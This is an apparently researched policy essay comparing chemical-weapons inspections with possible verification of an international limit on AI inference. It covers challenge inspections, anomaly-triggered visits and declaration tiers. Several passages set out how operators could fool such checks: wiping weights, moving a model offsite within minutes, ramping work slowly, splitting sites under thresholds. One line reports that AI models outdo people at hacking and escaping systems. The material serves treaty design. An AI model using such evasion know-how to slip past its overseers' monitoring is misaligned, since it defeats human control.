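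Each country also has an annual ceiling. Its Schedule 3 and OCPF inspections together can't exceed 20, or three plus 5 percent of its declared sites of those types, whichever is lower. A country with 40 such sites could receive at most five visits a year, or one for every eight sites. A country with 1,000 could receive at most 20, or one for every 50. The ceiling protects big chemical producers from constant inspections, but it gives the countries with the most plants the lowest maximum rate of inspection. India, one of the larger producers, hosted 22 inspections in 2023, of which 16 counted toward its ceiling. It hosted 383 between the start of the system and June 2024.

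### How many inspections take place each year

Before the pandemic, the OPCW did 241 industry inspections a year. Its target was 200 in each of 2024 and 2025, including 130 at "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that inspectors met the 2025 target with visits in 39 countries.

OPCW member states approved 210 inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). In *Agenda 10(e)*, the Indian delegation regretted the lower figure for 2026 and argued that the OPCW could afford 241 without a bigger budget. It later insisted in *Agenda Item 13* that 241 restored the old level and should not count as an increase. Britain welcomed the planned return to 241 in the UK government's *Statement to the 30th session of the Conference of States Parties*.

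The 2027 figure may change, because members set that year's spending only provisionally and planned to review it in 2026. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* includes the Executive Council's decision of 7 October 2026 on a draft 2027 budget. The full membership met in The Hague in late November, but it is unclear whether the revised budget keeps the 241 inspections.

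By 10 March, inspectors had completed 45 of the 210 inspections planned for 2026, but Arias warned that worsening security, rising travel costs and restrictions in several countries might prevent them from finishing the rest. On 23 November, the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told members that a quarter of the year's budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid in full. Deutsch (2026), in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, reported that she had told staff that operational activities would pause in December. She also warned that the OPCW might have to suspend planned operations from 1 January, according to Kommersant's *Глава ОЗХО предупредила о риске прекращения операций в организации с 1 января* (2026).

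If the OPCW carries out 241 inspections in 2027, and all 41 of the visits added since 2025 go to OCPFs, visiting each of those plants once would still take 26 years at that rate. Plants are chosen by lottery, so some would be visited again before others are visited at all. At a lower rate of 130 visits a year, with equal odds for every plant, about 36 percent of OCPFs would still not have been visited after 34 years.

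### What inspectors have found

The OPCW has carried out more than 4,000 industry inspections since 1997. None is publicly known to have found a declared commercial plant making chemical weapons. Inspectors mostly find poor paperwork, such as the gaps and errors in the 2024 declarations.

This clean record is weak evidence that no secret weapons program existed, because a program could easily have escaped such sparse inspections. If a state secretly converted a declared OCPF to weapons work, the chance of a routine visit would be about 3 percent over one year and 11 percent over four, at 2025 rates and if every plant were equally likely to be chosen. The plant would also have five days' notice. The record for Schedule 2 sites is more reassuring. With 49 visits to 229 sites, the average chance of a visit is about one in five each year, the site has only two days to prepare, and the team can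 stay for up to four days.

Routine inspections may do more good by discouraging the easiest form of cheating, which is to make weapons in suitable factories the state already has. Using them would save a great deal of money and time, but the state has declared them and foreign inspectors might visit. It therefore has a reason to build a secret plant instead, which costs more and gives other countries' intelligence agencies something to find.

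### Should visits move from Schedule 2 sites to OCPFs?

Member states have argued for two decades about how to divide the fixed number of inspections each year. In the last years before the pandemic, about 170 of the 241 annual inspections went to OCPFs and about 40 to Schedule 2 sites. Since then the total has fallen to 200 while the number at Schedule 2 sites has risen to 49, so most of the cut has been in OCPF inspections.

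Several Western governments and Rogelio Pfirter, the Director-General from 2002 to 2010, are among those who want more OCPF visits. They point out that inspectors have been to most Schedule 2 sites repeatedly and rarely learn much from another trip. Most OCPFs have never had a visit, and some would be easier to convert to weapons production than a plant built to make only thiodiglycol. Many developing countries, including India and China, have replied that the Convention ranks chemicals by risk and that inspections should follow the ranking. A Schedule 2 chemical may be one reaction away from a weapon, while a typical OCPF makes something like a solvent or a plastic ingredient. National interest also plays a part, since established industrial countries are tired of repeat visits to the same Schedule 2 plants, and the growth in unlisted chemicals has been largely in Asia.

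The second group has the stronger case on moving visits. Shifting 20 a year from Schedule 2 sites to OCPFs would lengthen the Schedule 2 round from 4.7 years to nearly 8, but shorten the OCPF round only from 34 years to 30. The first group is right, though, that some OCPFs matter more than many Schedule 2 sites. The OPCW would gain more by identifying those plants, for instance by asking each OCPF to declare whether it has multipurpose, corrosion-resistant equipment, and then giving them a much higher chance of being selected for inspection.

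## What happens when a state suspects cheating?

Routine inspections cover only the sites that governments have declared. Under Article IX of the Convention, a government that suspects a secret weapons plant elsewhere, or hidden activity at a declared one, can ask the suspected state for an explanation or demand a challenge inspection. A challenge inspection is a short-notice visit to any place the requesting government names. States have asked for explanations, but by mid-2025 none had demanded a challenge inspection.

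### Asking for an explanation

The mildest step is a direct question from one government to another. Under the rules in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, the questioned state must answer within 10 days, with enough information to settle the doubt. The two governments can also agree on a visit without the OPCW.

A government can instead send its question through the Executive Council. The Council passes it on within 24 hours, the suspected state has 10 days to reply, and the Council forwards the reply within another 24 hours. If the reply is inadequate, the asking state can have the Council request more information, and the Council may call for a group of experts to examine what is available. The asking state can then request a special session of the Council and, if the doubt remains after 60 days, a special session of all the member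 states. These steps do not give inspectors the right to enter a building.

States disagree about whether they must consult a suspected violator before requesting a challenge inspection. Under Article IX, states "should, whenever possible, first make every effort" to resolve a doubt by consultation, but "without prejudice" to their right to a challenge inspection. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) reports that China, Iran and Russia have argued that a state must exhaust consultation first. The European Union replies that the negotiators deliberately replaced "shall make every effort" with the weaker wording. The EU has the better legal argument, but both approaches carry practical risks. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) summarizes a workshop of 28 experts, who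 thought that many countries would take a challenge without prior talks as an insult, but that asking first might prompt a violator to remove the evidence.

### Demanding a challenge inspection

The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council at the same time. It names the suspected state, the point of entry, the size and type of the site, the suspected violation and the information behind the suspicion. The exact location can come later, as long as the suspected state receives it at least 12 hours before the inspectors arrive.

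The Council has 12 hours from receiving the request to stop the inspection. Most of its important decisions need a two-thirds majority in favor, but the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of all 41 members, or 31, vote against it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the scope of the Convention. A member's absence therefore has the same effect as a vote for the inspection. The accuser and the accused can't vote, so if both sit on the Council, 31 of the other 39 members would have to object.

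The US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* gives the rest of the timetable, from Part X of the Verification Annex. These are the deadlines for an undeclared site:

| Step | Latest time |
|---|---|
| Suspected state learns the location | 12 hours before the team lands |
| It starts recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after landing |
| It accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours after landing |
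| The team reaches the site | 36 hours after landing |
| Bargaining over the perimeter ends | 72 hours after the team reaches the site |
| The team gets access | 108 hours after landing |
| The inspection ends | 84 hours after access begins, unless the host agrees to more |

The perimeter is the line around the area that inspectors will examine. The accuser draws it at least 10 metres outside any building. The host can propose a different line, but it must enclose the whole of the requested area, so the host can't use it to exclude a building. Proposing a different line can still gain the host time. It can also enlarge the area, which gives the inspectors more to search and a cheat more places to hide things.

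While the two sides bargain, inspectors at the perimeter film the exits and may check trucks that leave. They have no right to search people or private cars, and the workshop experts pointed out that incriminating documents could be carried out that way. The host may also have 48 hours between learning the location and the inspectors' arrival at the gates.

Once inside, the team negotiates over what it may see, under the managed access rules. The 84 hours run day and night. The OPCW estimated in 2002 that a team could collect and analyze at most about seven samples on site. The final report is due within 30 days. The Council then considers whether the state broke the Convention and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to pay some of the cost.

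Inspectors get access sooner at declared plants that handle scheduled chemicals. The team must reach the perimeter within 24 hours of landing and get access after a briefing of up to three hours. But "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs) don't count as declared for this purpose, although they make up most of the facilities that states declare.

### Why has nobody demanded one?

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) confirms that no state had requested a challenge inspection since 1997. Nor had any state requested an investigation of alleged use, the Convention's separate procedure for examining the scene of a reported attack. No request for a challenge inspection had become public by the end of November 2026.

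In 2000 the United States publicly accused Iran of holding several thousand tonnes of chemical agent, and Cuba accused the United States of breaking the Convention at its Guantanamo Bay base, but neither accuser asked for an inspection. Governments rarely explain why they did not act, so any account of their motives is partly guesswork.

Fear of retaliation is one likely reason states hold back from requesting an inspection, since a challenged state could demand to see a sensitive site in the accuser's territory. Greengarden suggests that several states request an inspection together to spread the risk, and expects the Council to block retaliatory requests. That expectation looks optimistic, because blocking any request takes 31 votes, which makes a retaliatory request almost as hard to block as a sincere one. The states with the most secret military sites have the most to lose from retaliation,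 and they also tend to have the best intelligence about other states.

A challenge inspection that found nothing would also help the accused state. Its accuser could request as many more as it liked, but each one that found nothing would make the next harder to defend. A clean result might not settle the matter, though. In 2017 the OPCW began inspecting Barzah, a research center near Damascus, under a special Council decision. According to Greengarden, Syria learned of the first visit on 19 January and, after a postponement on security grounds, let the team in on 25 February. Two inspections that year found no scheduled chemicals, but in April 2018 the United States, Britain and France bombed the center, calling it part of Syria's weapons program. The inspectors may have missed something, or the allies may have bombed the wrong building.

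A state that requests a challenge inspection must supply "all appropriate information" behind its suspicion, which may reveal how it gathers intelligence. Jonathan Tucker, the editor of the workshop report, thought this might explain American reluctance to request one in Iran. Greengarden replies that in Syria thousands of phone videos had already provided public evidence. But the videos mostly showed where the gas landed. A challenge inspection needs the location of a factory or storage site, which usually comes from satellites, intercepted calls or informants.

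States also had gentler tools. *Compliance Management Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Trapp, 2019) describes how the OPCW treated missing declarations and weak national laws as gaps to fix, and avoided calling them "non-compliance" to prevent ill feeling. For more serious matters, the OPCW has sent special missions to Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Germany, Ukraine and Britain. Many of these were technical assistance visits, in which a state invites OPCW experts to help it investigate. Trapp, who worked at the OPCW for 13 years, thinks these methods worked well until attackers used sarin and chlorine in Syria.

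The availability of gentler tools best explains the lack of challenge inspections where the visited state was a victim that wanted help, as Britain was after the Salisbury poisoning. It explains much less about Iran, where fear of exposing intelligence sources or finding nothing seems a more plausible reason. The lack of past challenges also discourages new ones, because the first in nearly thirty years would be a major diplomatic event. Some states haven't even done the paperwork that would let a team move quickly. In May 2025, 51 had not named a point of entry and 107 had not told the OPCW which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

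A more hopeful explanation is that the mere possibility of a challenge inspection deters cheating. It did not deter Syria.

### Syria's undeclared weapons

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared 27 production facilities. The OPCW has verified the destruction of all of them, and of the declared chemicals that Syria shipped abroad in 2014. In September 2013 the Council also let inspectors visit other sites that a member state linked to the program, with some exceptions, so the formal challenge procedure was less necessary in Syria than elsewhere.

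Syria's declaration was false. From 2014 onwards, OPCW experts found gaps and contradictions in it, which they grouped into 26 issues. Only 7 had been resolved by May 2026. The chemical attacks also continued. Greengarden cites researchers who documented at least 336 during the war and attributed about 98 percent to the government. In July 2020 the Council gave Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons, and Syria did not comply. In April 2021 the member states suspended some of Syria's rights in the OPCW, but it still did not comply.

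The main change came in December 2024, when Bashar al-Assad's government fell and the new authorities began to cooperate. The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that more than 100 locations beyond the 26 Syria had declared may have been involved in chemical weapons work. By May 2026 inspectors had visited more than 20 of these and concluded that at least four might have to be declared. That month a team found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets, at several sites. In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 undeclared aerial bombs, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026).

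Delay led to the loss of evidence in Syria even though the government was willing to cooperate. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. Security problems postponed the inspectors' visit until 27 January 2026, and by then the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said the cylinders had left the base on 24 December and had reportedly ended up at a scrapyard, where inspectors saw parts that may have come from them.

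Greengarden argued in 2020 that a challenge inspection was still worth trying, because allies confident enough to fire 76 missiles at Barzah could surely have given inspectors its coordinates. An inspection might well have exposed one site, but with 84 hours at each site and a hostile government to deal with, inspectors could hardly have exposed all of Syria's program, which may have involved more than 100 sites. The OPCW learned where to look mostly from documents and people who had worked on the program, which it gained access to after the government changed.

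### Sudan in 2026

The Sudan case shows how clarification works while the suspected government is still in power. The Sudanese army is accused of using chlorine and other chemical weapons in the country's civil war. By March 2026 the states concerned were exchanging questions and answers under Article IX, and the Council was overseeing the exchange. Fernando Arias, then Director-General, told the Council that he had received no sufficiently substantiated request for anything more, and that his staff had no authority to act on their own initiative.

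Eight months later the questions were still unresolved. The Washington Post had reported that videos, documents and messages pointed to a secret stockpile of chlorine weapons, tests of chlorine bombs and a list of targets. *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026), from the Russian state agency Sputnik, adds that Arias's successor, Sabrina Dallafior, offered Sudan technical help to investigate the reports and asked states with relevant information to share it. Sudan answered that a national committee had begun to check the allegations, according to allAfrica's *Sudan Participates in 31st Conference of States Parties to Chemical Weapons Convention* (2026).

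So a state can meet the 10-day deadline without answering the question. Meanwhile, Sudan, the suspected state, is a member of the Executive Council, which is judging its case. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Sudan will lose its seat, but not until the next term begins in May 2027.

A state that believed the reports could legally request a challenge inspection of a specific depot. But the inspection might prove little, because inspectors who found chlorine cylinders would still have to show what they were for. Bombs adapted to carry chlorine would be much stronger evidence, but they would also be much easier to move in the two days before inspectors reached the depot.

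### Would a challenge inspection work at a data center?

Suppose a treaty limited AI inference and copied the Convention's timetable, and one state accused another of running a forbidden model at a particular data center. The accused state would get 12 hours' notice and then have up to 108 hours before it had to let inspectors in, or up to five days in total.

Chemical evidence can often survive a five-day delay. Greengarden cites a forensic team that found traces of sarin and mustard gas in a Kurdish village in northern Iraq more than four years after Iraqi aircraft had bombed it. Chlorine disperses quickly, but it can react with wood, concrete and soil and leave compounds that inspectors can find later.

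A workload (a computing job running on AI chips) leaves no such residue. The operator can stop it in seconds, erase the weights and load a permitted model. It could keep a copy of the forbidden model by sending the file elsewhere first. A hypothetical 2-terabyte file would take less than three minutes to send over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. Inspectors filming trucks at the gate would not see the transfer.

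Speeding up the timetable would not solve this. Even on the fast track for declared chemical plants, a host can have 39 hours between learning the location and letting inspectors in. The interruption would also do little harm to a cheat, because the notice, the wait and the inspection add up to at most 204 hours, or about 2 percent of a year. A company could stop the forbidden work, wait until the inspection ended and start again.

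Some evidence would survive, because a state couldn't remove or hide a building with 50,000 AI chips, a cooling plant and a high-voltage power supply in five days. A challenge inspection could therefore work well against an undeclared data center, where the presence of the chips would be the violation. It would be much weaker at a declared one, because inspectors can't tell from an idle machine how much work it did last year, which weights it loaded or what the work was for.

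The evidence would have to exist before anyone made an accusation. Operators could keep logs of their workloads and regularly deposit a digital fingerprint of each log with the inspectors, so that later changes would show. In a challenge, inspectors would mainly demand the full log for particular weeks and compare it with the fingerprint, the power bills and the machines. This would not catch forbidden work on chips the operator left out of the log, so inspectors would also need to know how many chips there were.

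The Convention's access rules would also need to change. They allow a host to cover its computers and log them off, which is reasonable in a chemical plant, where the computers usually matter little to the inspection, but in a data center they hold most of the evidence. The workshop experts also noted that the OPCW did not recruit specialists in forensic computing, who would be indispensable for inspecting data centers.

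A state would probably also have stronger reasons not to accuse anyone. In the workshop's fictional case, the accuser relied on an informant, intercepted phone calls and infrared images of unusual activity at night. Data centers are busy every night, so images would reveal less. The accuser would depend more on informants and intercepts, the sources it would least want to expose. An inspection would also be more likely to find nothing, because a cheat could clean up quickly.

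### Letting an anomaly start the inspection

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a 2026 proposal from Uppsala University by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, suggests a way to start inspections without one state accusing another. A worldwide monitoring network would collect power-grid data, chip export records, patterns of cloud use and readings that operators volunteer. An anomaly in the computing data could then trigger an inspection automatically. The researchers argue that verification can't depend on accusations, because states don't use challenge inspections when the violator has a great power behind it.

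The proposal leaves the details open, but a hypothetical case shows how an investigation might work. A data center that serves chatbot users in one region draws 28 megawatts in the evening and 18 at night, when most users are asleep. Then for two weeks it draws 28 megawatts all night. The monitoring system flags the change, and the inspectors ask for the logs from those two weeks. They visit the site if the explanation is unconvincing.

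This would remove several of the obstacles that have kept challenge inspections unused, because there would be no accuser to retaliate against and no informant to expose. It would also help with speed, because the system would have recorded the suspicious reading before the operator knew anyone was interested. An operator could still avoid suspicion by increasing the forbidden work so slowly that no single week looked odd.

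False alarms are a serious problem because data centers in a fast-growing industry often change what they do for innocent reasons. The data center in the example might have taken on customers in another time zone, started training a model or begun running research agents overnight, and only some of those changes would matter to an inference limit. Suppose the network checked 1,000 data centers every week and wrongly flagged an honest one once in every 1,000 checks. It would raise about 52 false alarms a year. If two sites were cheating and the system caught both, fewer than 4 in 100 alarms would be genuine. With one error in every 100 checks, there would be about 520 false alarms a year, more than twice the number of industry inspections the OPCW carried out in 2025.

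The inspectors could handle some of this by asking first and visiting only if the answer was poor. But they would have to decide how sensitive the triggers should be, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues list among the work still to do.

Consent may be harder to get. Governments have so far kept the power to decide whether to inspect a suspected state, which is why the OPCW's staff could not act on their own in Sudan. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has a global network of seismic, sound and radioactivity detectors that is probably the best existing model for the proposal. But a detection does not automatically trigger an on-site inspection. A state must request one, as Open Nuclear Network (2024) explains, and at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve it.

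Governments would also argue about whether to publish the formula. An operator who knew it could keep power use just inside the limits, but governments that didn't know it would be agreeing to inspections on grounds they couldn't examine, and would suspect that someone had tuned it against them. A workable compromise might be to publish the types of data used and cap the number of triggered visits per country each year, while inspectors kept the exact thresholds secret. Much of the data would come from the state under suspicion, so gaps in it would also have to count as anomalies.

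States already accept that the OPCW selects OCPFs for inspection at random, and a visit carries no stigma because any plant can be selected. An AI inspectorate could use the same approach by mixing triggered visits with random ones and not announcing which was which. With 54 triggered visits and 100 random ones in a year, an inspected company's neighbors and investors would have little reason to think it had done anything wrong.

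## What would a declaration list for AI inference contain?

An inspectorate needs a list of sites to choose from, whether it picks them at random or in response to an anomaly. Under the CWC, a government must report a plant if it makes certain chemicals, such as thiodiglycol, or more than 200 tonnes of unlisted organic chemicals. An AI agreement would need a different criterion, ideally one that inspectors can check and that rises and falls with the danger. Chips are easy to check but a poor guide to danger. The model being run is a much better guide, but inspectors would find it hard to check.

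### What to count

Chips correspond to a chemical plant's reactors. Inspectors can count them, and a company would struggle to hide 50,000 of them before a visit. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that a threshold can refer either to processing speed or to the total number of operations. A chip count measures only speed, so it doesn't distinguish a site that sat idle all year from one with the same chips that ran day and night.

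Chip-hours work more like annual tonnage. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting." A data center keeps a register of what its chips did, verifiers check it, and the operator shows that too few unexplained hours remain for a violation. This is the material balance from the thiodiglycol plant, with hours in place of tonnes. However, a small error could hide a lot of forbidden work. A site with 50,000 H100-equivalents has 438 million H100-equivalent hours in a year. If the register accounts for 418 million, the gap is under 5 percent, and faulty chips or idle time might explain all of it. On recent chips, the missing hours would be enough to run about 50,000 AI agents around the clock.

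Tokens seem a more natural unit, since they are what inference produces, but companies count them in different ways. A coding agent sends the model its whole history at every step, including the files it has read and the results of its commands. The chips store their work on earlier text in a cache, so they need to process only the new text. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes recordings of real coding agents in which the median request had 140,000 input tokens, and the cache could in theory supply 99.2 percent of the input. A regulator could count such a request as 140,000 tokens or, without the cached input, as about 1,100. The chip benchmark in Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology* includes cached input in its total. Epoch AI prefers output tokens in *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026), and estimates that output makes up only about 130 million of the 1.2 billion tokens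 a second that Google reports.

A declared token count would come from the operator's own software, so inspectors would have to audit that software as well. A token from a small translation model would also count the same as one from a model that can hack into a bank.

The model is the closest equivalent to a listed chemical. A list of models could copy the CWC's family entries, so that an entry covered every version made from the listed model by further training. But these entries would miss models made by distillation, which trains a new model on the answers of an existing one, because the new model may share no weights with the listed one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that developers can use distillation to get similar abilities with much less computing. It would make more sense to define entries by what a model can do in agreed tests, however it was made. The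 tests would have to include the software around the model, because a modest model can become a powerful agent once it has tools and memory (Ansari, *Beyond Training*, 2026).

Ansari also rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying and enforcing rules on inference, and found none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the models itself and wants to cheat. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that verification can't settle whether a rule is the right one. Inspectors might prove that a model scored below the agreed level on a test, but that level might still be too high.

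A workable list would therefore probably combine units. The model a site runs would determine how closely to watch the site, chip-hours would measure how much it runs that model, and a chip count would put large sites on the list even if their operators claim to run nothing of interest.

### From chips to tokens to agents

Negotiators who set a threshold in chips need to know what those chips could do. For example, 100,000 H100-equivalents is about 6 percent of OpenAI's estimated fleet at the end of 2025.

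Epoch AI estimated how fast racks of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips could run Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model. The chips first process a request's whole input at once, which mostly takes arithmetic. They then write the answer one token at a time, rereading the weights and the cache from memory for each one, so the speed of this stage depends mostly on memory speed. In theory, a rack should produce more than 600,000 output tokens a second. After fitting the calculation to 111 benchmark runs, Epoch AI lowered its estimate to 400,000 for requests with 8,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output.

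Epoch AI counts a GB200 as 2.53 H100-equivalents, so a rack equals 182, and 100,000 H100-equivalents fill about 549 racks. Those racks would produce 220 million output tokens a second, or 19 trillion a day. Epoch AI assumes that each user wants at least 35 tokens a second, and at that rate the racks could serve about 6.3 million users, or agents, at once.

Agents read far more than they write, which lowers the number of agents the chips can run. Epoch AI's estimate for the world's GB200 and GB300 chips falls from 20 billion output tokens a second to 6 billion with 25,000 tokens of input per request, and to 500 million with 128,000. In proportion, the 100,000 H100-equivalents would produce 5.7 trillion tokens a day at the shorter input length, enough for 1.9 million agents, and about 0.5 trillion at the longer one, enough for 160,000. The figure of 160,000 is probably too low for coding agents,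 because the calculation assumes every input is processed from scratch, and real agents reuse their cache.

As a rough check, NVIDIA reports that in one benchmark a GB300 chip can serve 57.5 coding agents at once and an older H200 only 1.4, with each agent running the open-weight model DeepSeek-V4-Pro at about 30 tokens a second. If a GB300 counts the same as a GB200, 100,000 H100-equivalents could run 2.3 million agents on GB300s but only 140,000 on H200s, about a sixteenth as many. H100-equivalents don't capture this difference because they compare only the chips' on-paper speed in 8-bit arithmetic. The newer racks also use faster 4-bit arithmetic and connect 72 chips closely enough to work as one machine. Some of the gap may come from tuning. According to Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026), NVIDIA configured the GB300 systems, while the benchmark's own staff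 set up the H200s and may have left more room for improvement.

The number of agents also depends on model size. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion of its weights for each token and the smaller V4-Flash uses 13 billion, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA Beats Everyone To DeepSeek V4 With Day-0 Blackwell Support*. Epoch AI guessed 50 to 300 billion for GPT-5. The two model-size rows in the table assume that the number of agents is inversely proportional to the number of weights used for each token, which is only roughly true.

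| What 100,000 H100-equivalents are running | Agents at once |
|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 on GB200s, 8,000 tokens of input per request | 6.3 million |
| Same, 25,000 tokens of input | 1.9 million |
| Same, 128,000 tokens of input | 160,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300s, coding benchmark | 2.3 million |
| Same, on H200s | 140,000 |
| A model with 13 billion active weights, on GB300s | about 8.6 million |
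| A model with 300 billion active weights, on GB300s | about 370,000 |

The highest figure is about 60 times the lowest, and better software can change all of them within weeks. PyTorch reports that between April and June 2026 the throughput of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on GB300 chips rose from about 2,200 to 11,200 tokens a second per chip, with no change in the speed each user saw. Part of the gain came from having the model predict several tokens ahead. *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a 100-fold improvement in 26 days, presumably from a very poor starting point.

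Operators also choose how fast each user's answer arrives. In one setup SemiAnalysis tested, raising the speed from 25 to 260 tokens a second per user cut each chip's total output from about 5,900 to 200 tokens a second.

A treaty could perhaps define its thresholds by the number of agents, but converting agents into human workers gives an estimate far too vague to enforce. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the 480,000 H100-equivalents it thought OpenAI used for inference amounted to about 19 trillion tokens a day and 7 million "digital workers," with a 90 percent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million workers. Much of the uncertainty comes from how many tokens equal a day of human work. An estimate based on human thinking speed is about 240,000, but GPT-5 needed 800,000 to 8 million to do eight hours' worth of software tasks.

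### An illustrative list

The list below is an invented example with three tiers. Real negotiators would surely choose other numbers.

| Tier | What it covers | Declare | Open to routine inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Restricted models | Models that can do grave harm with little human help in agreed tests, such as breaking into well-defended networks | Any use | Any use |
| 2. Frontier models | Other models close to the best available on agreed tests | Above 1 million H100-equivalent hours a year at one site | Above 10 million hours |
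| 3. General computing capacity | AI chips at any site, whatever they run | Above 1,000 H100-equivalents installed | Above 10,000 installed |

Tier 1 has no minimum quantity because a dangerous hacking operation would need few chips. Based on the benchmark figures, a single rack of GB300s could run more than 4,000 agents. An exemption like the CWC's 100-gram allowance for laboratories could leave such an operation undeclared.

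Tier 2 uses hours because a site may run a frontier model on thousands of chips for a month and then switch to something else. One million hours a year is about 114 H100-equivalents running continuously, or roughly 2,600 agents on GB300s. Ten million hours would support about 26,000 agents. Epoch AI put the total staff of the frontier AI companies at around 10,000 in 2025. An agent isn't equivalent to an employee, but a site that can run more than twice that many agents could do a lot of AI research. The tenfold gap between the declaration and inspection thresholds copies Schedule 2, and would let many ordinary businesses declare their sites without being inspected. A company could try to stay under either threshold by splitting its work among several sites.

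Tier 3 is the counterpart of the CWC's "other chemical production facilities" (OCPFs). A site that runs only permitted models can load a forbidden one in minutes, much as a versatile chemical plant can switch products. The inspection threshold is 10,000 H100-equivalents because satellites reliably detect data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, which Koopmanschap and Barten equate to that many chips. A government that left such a site off its declaration would run a real risk of being caught. Sites with 1,000 to 10,000 H100-equivalents would only file a short form.

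Existing proposals set very different thresholds. A 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, told companies to report any single-site cluster that could perform 10^20 operations a second for AI training. In 8-bit arithmetic, that is about 50,000 H100-equivalents. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) would allow no more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities. That much capacity in GB300s could run about 360 agents. Its purpose is to stop superintelligence altogether, which justifies a very low threshold. Applied to a limit on inference, the same threshold would cover thousands of university departments and small firms.

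The list has no counterpart to Schedule 3, which covers dangerous chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The nearest equivalent would be older models with published weights, which anyone can download. Nobody could track everyone who runs one, so a big site that runs them would fall under tier 3.

A tier 2 declaration could resemble the one for thiodiglycol. It would name the models, give the hours used for each, divide those hours between outside customers and the company's own research, and forecast the next year. A tier 3 form could ask for the owner, the address, the number of chips within a broad range and the main activity. It should also ask how fast the chips can exchange data with one another and with the outside, which would help inspectors find the versatile sites, something OCPF forms do badly. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast links among themselves and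 a very slow link to everything else. Such a group can serve text to users but can't usefully join a large training run.

The treaty would also have to specify who files the declaration, or two companies could each assume that the other had reported the same racks. OpenAI and Anthropic rent virtually all their chips from cloud companies, which also sell access to the two developers' models themselves. When Epoch AI estimated how much computing each developer uses, it had to decide whom to credit for the computing behind those sales, and that choice could change its estimates by 10 to 25 percent. The simplest rule would probably require the building's operator to declare the chips and each large tenant to tell the operator which listed models it runs.

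### Can the ban depend on purpose?

An AI treaty could borrow the CWC's general purpose criterion and ban certain uses of any model, listed or not, such as attacks on another country's power grid. This would help because no list will ever be complete. The nerve agent used to poison Alexei Navalny, for example, was not on the CWC's schedules.

The criterion would be much less useful to inspectors. In September 2026 OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki wrote that AI models already outdo people at hacking into computer systems and escaping from them, according to Fortune (2026). A hospital's security team can use that ability to find and fix a flaw. A criminal can use the same model on the same chips to find the same flaw and steal patient records, and the main difference is whether the hospital gave permission. The model may also be helping a doctor read a scan an hour later.

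To learn the purpose of inference, inspectors would have to know what users asked and what the model did. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers running automated classifiers over the content of all inference, including prompts, tool use and answers, to find forbidden research. It notes that, besides reducing privacy, this method would give high confidence only if virtually all the relevant clusters were monitored, because inference needs relatively few chips.

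Quantity can still give some evidence of purpose, as it does with nerve agents. Suppose a hospital group with 20,000 staff declares 10,000 H100-equivalents of frontier-model use, all for medicine. Epoch AI estimates that Meta, one of the heaviest corporate users of AI, generated about 1 million output tokens a day per employee. If the hospital group's staff generated as many per person, they would need 20 billion tokens a day, or about 350 H100-equivalents at the rate worked out above for requests with 25,000 input tokens. Inspectors could reasonably ask what the other 9,650 were for. The group might have a good answer, such as a drug-discovery program, but it would have to show some evidence.

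This wouldn't expose a small team of hackers hidden inside a large, legitimate business. A treaty should probably make the purpose rule legally binding, leave most of its enforcement to national police and intelligence services, and not promise that inspectors can verify it.

### How fast the numbers would go out of date

The CWC's schedules changed only once between 1997 and 2020, and the change took effect 27 months after the Salisbury poisoning. Chemistry changes slowly enough that the delay caused little more than embarrassment, but AI changes much faster. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold each year, which would be about twelvefold in 27 months. The estimate dates from 2024, before AI agents did much research, so the current rate may well be higher.

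The 2023 US order required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, before efficiency gains had much time to undermine the threshold. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, uses the same figure. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, OpenAI proposed a federal framework in June 2026 that would codify state laws of this kind, including New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315.

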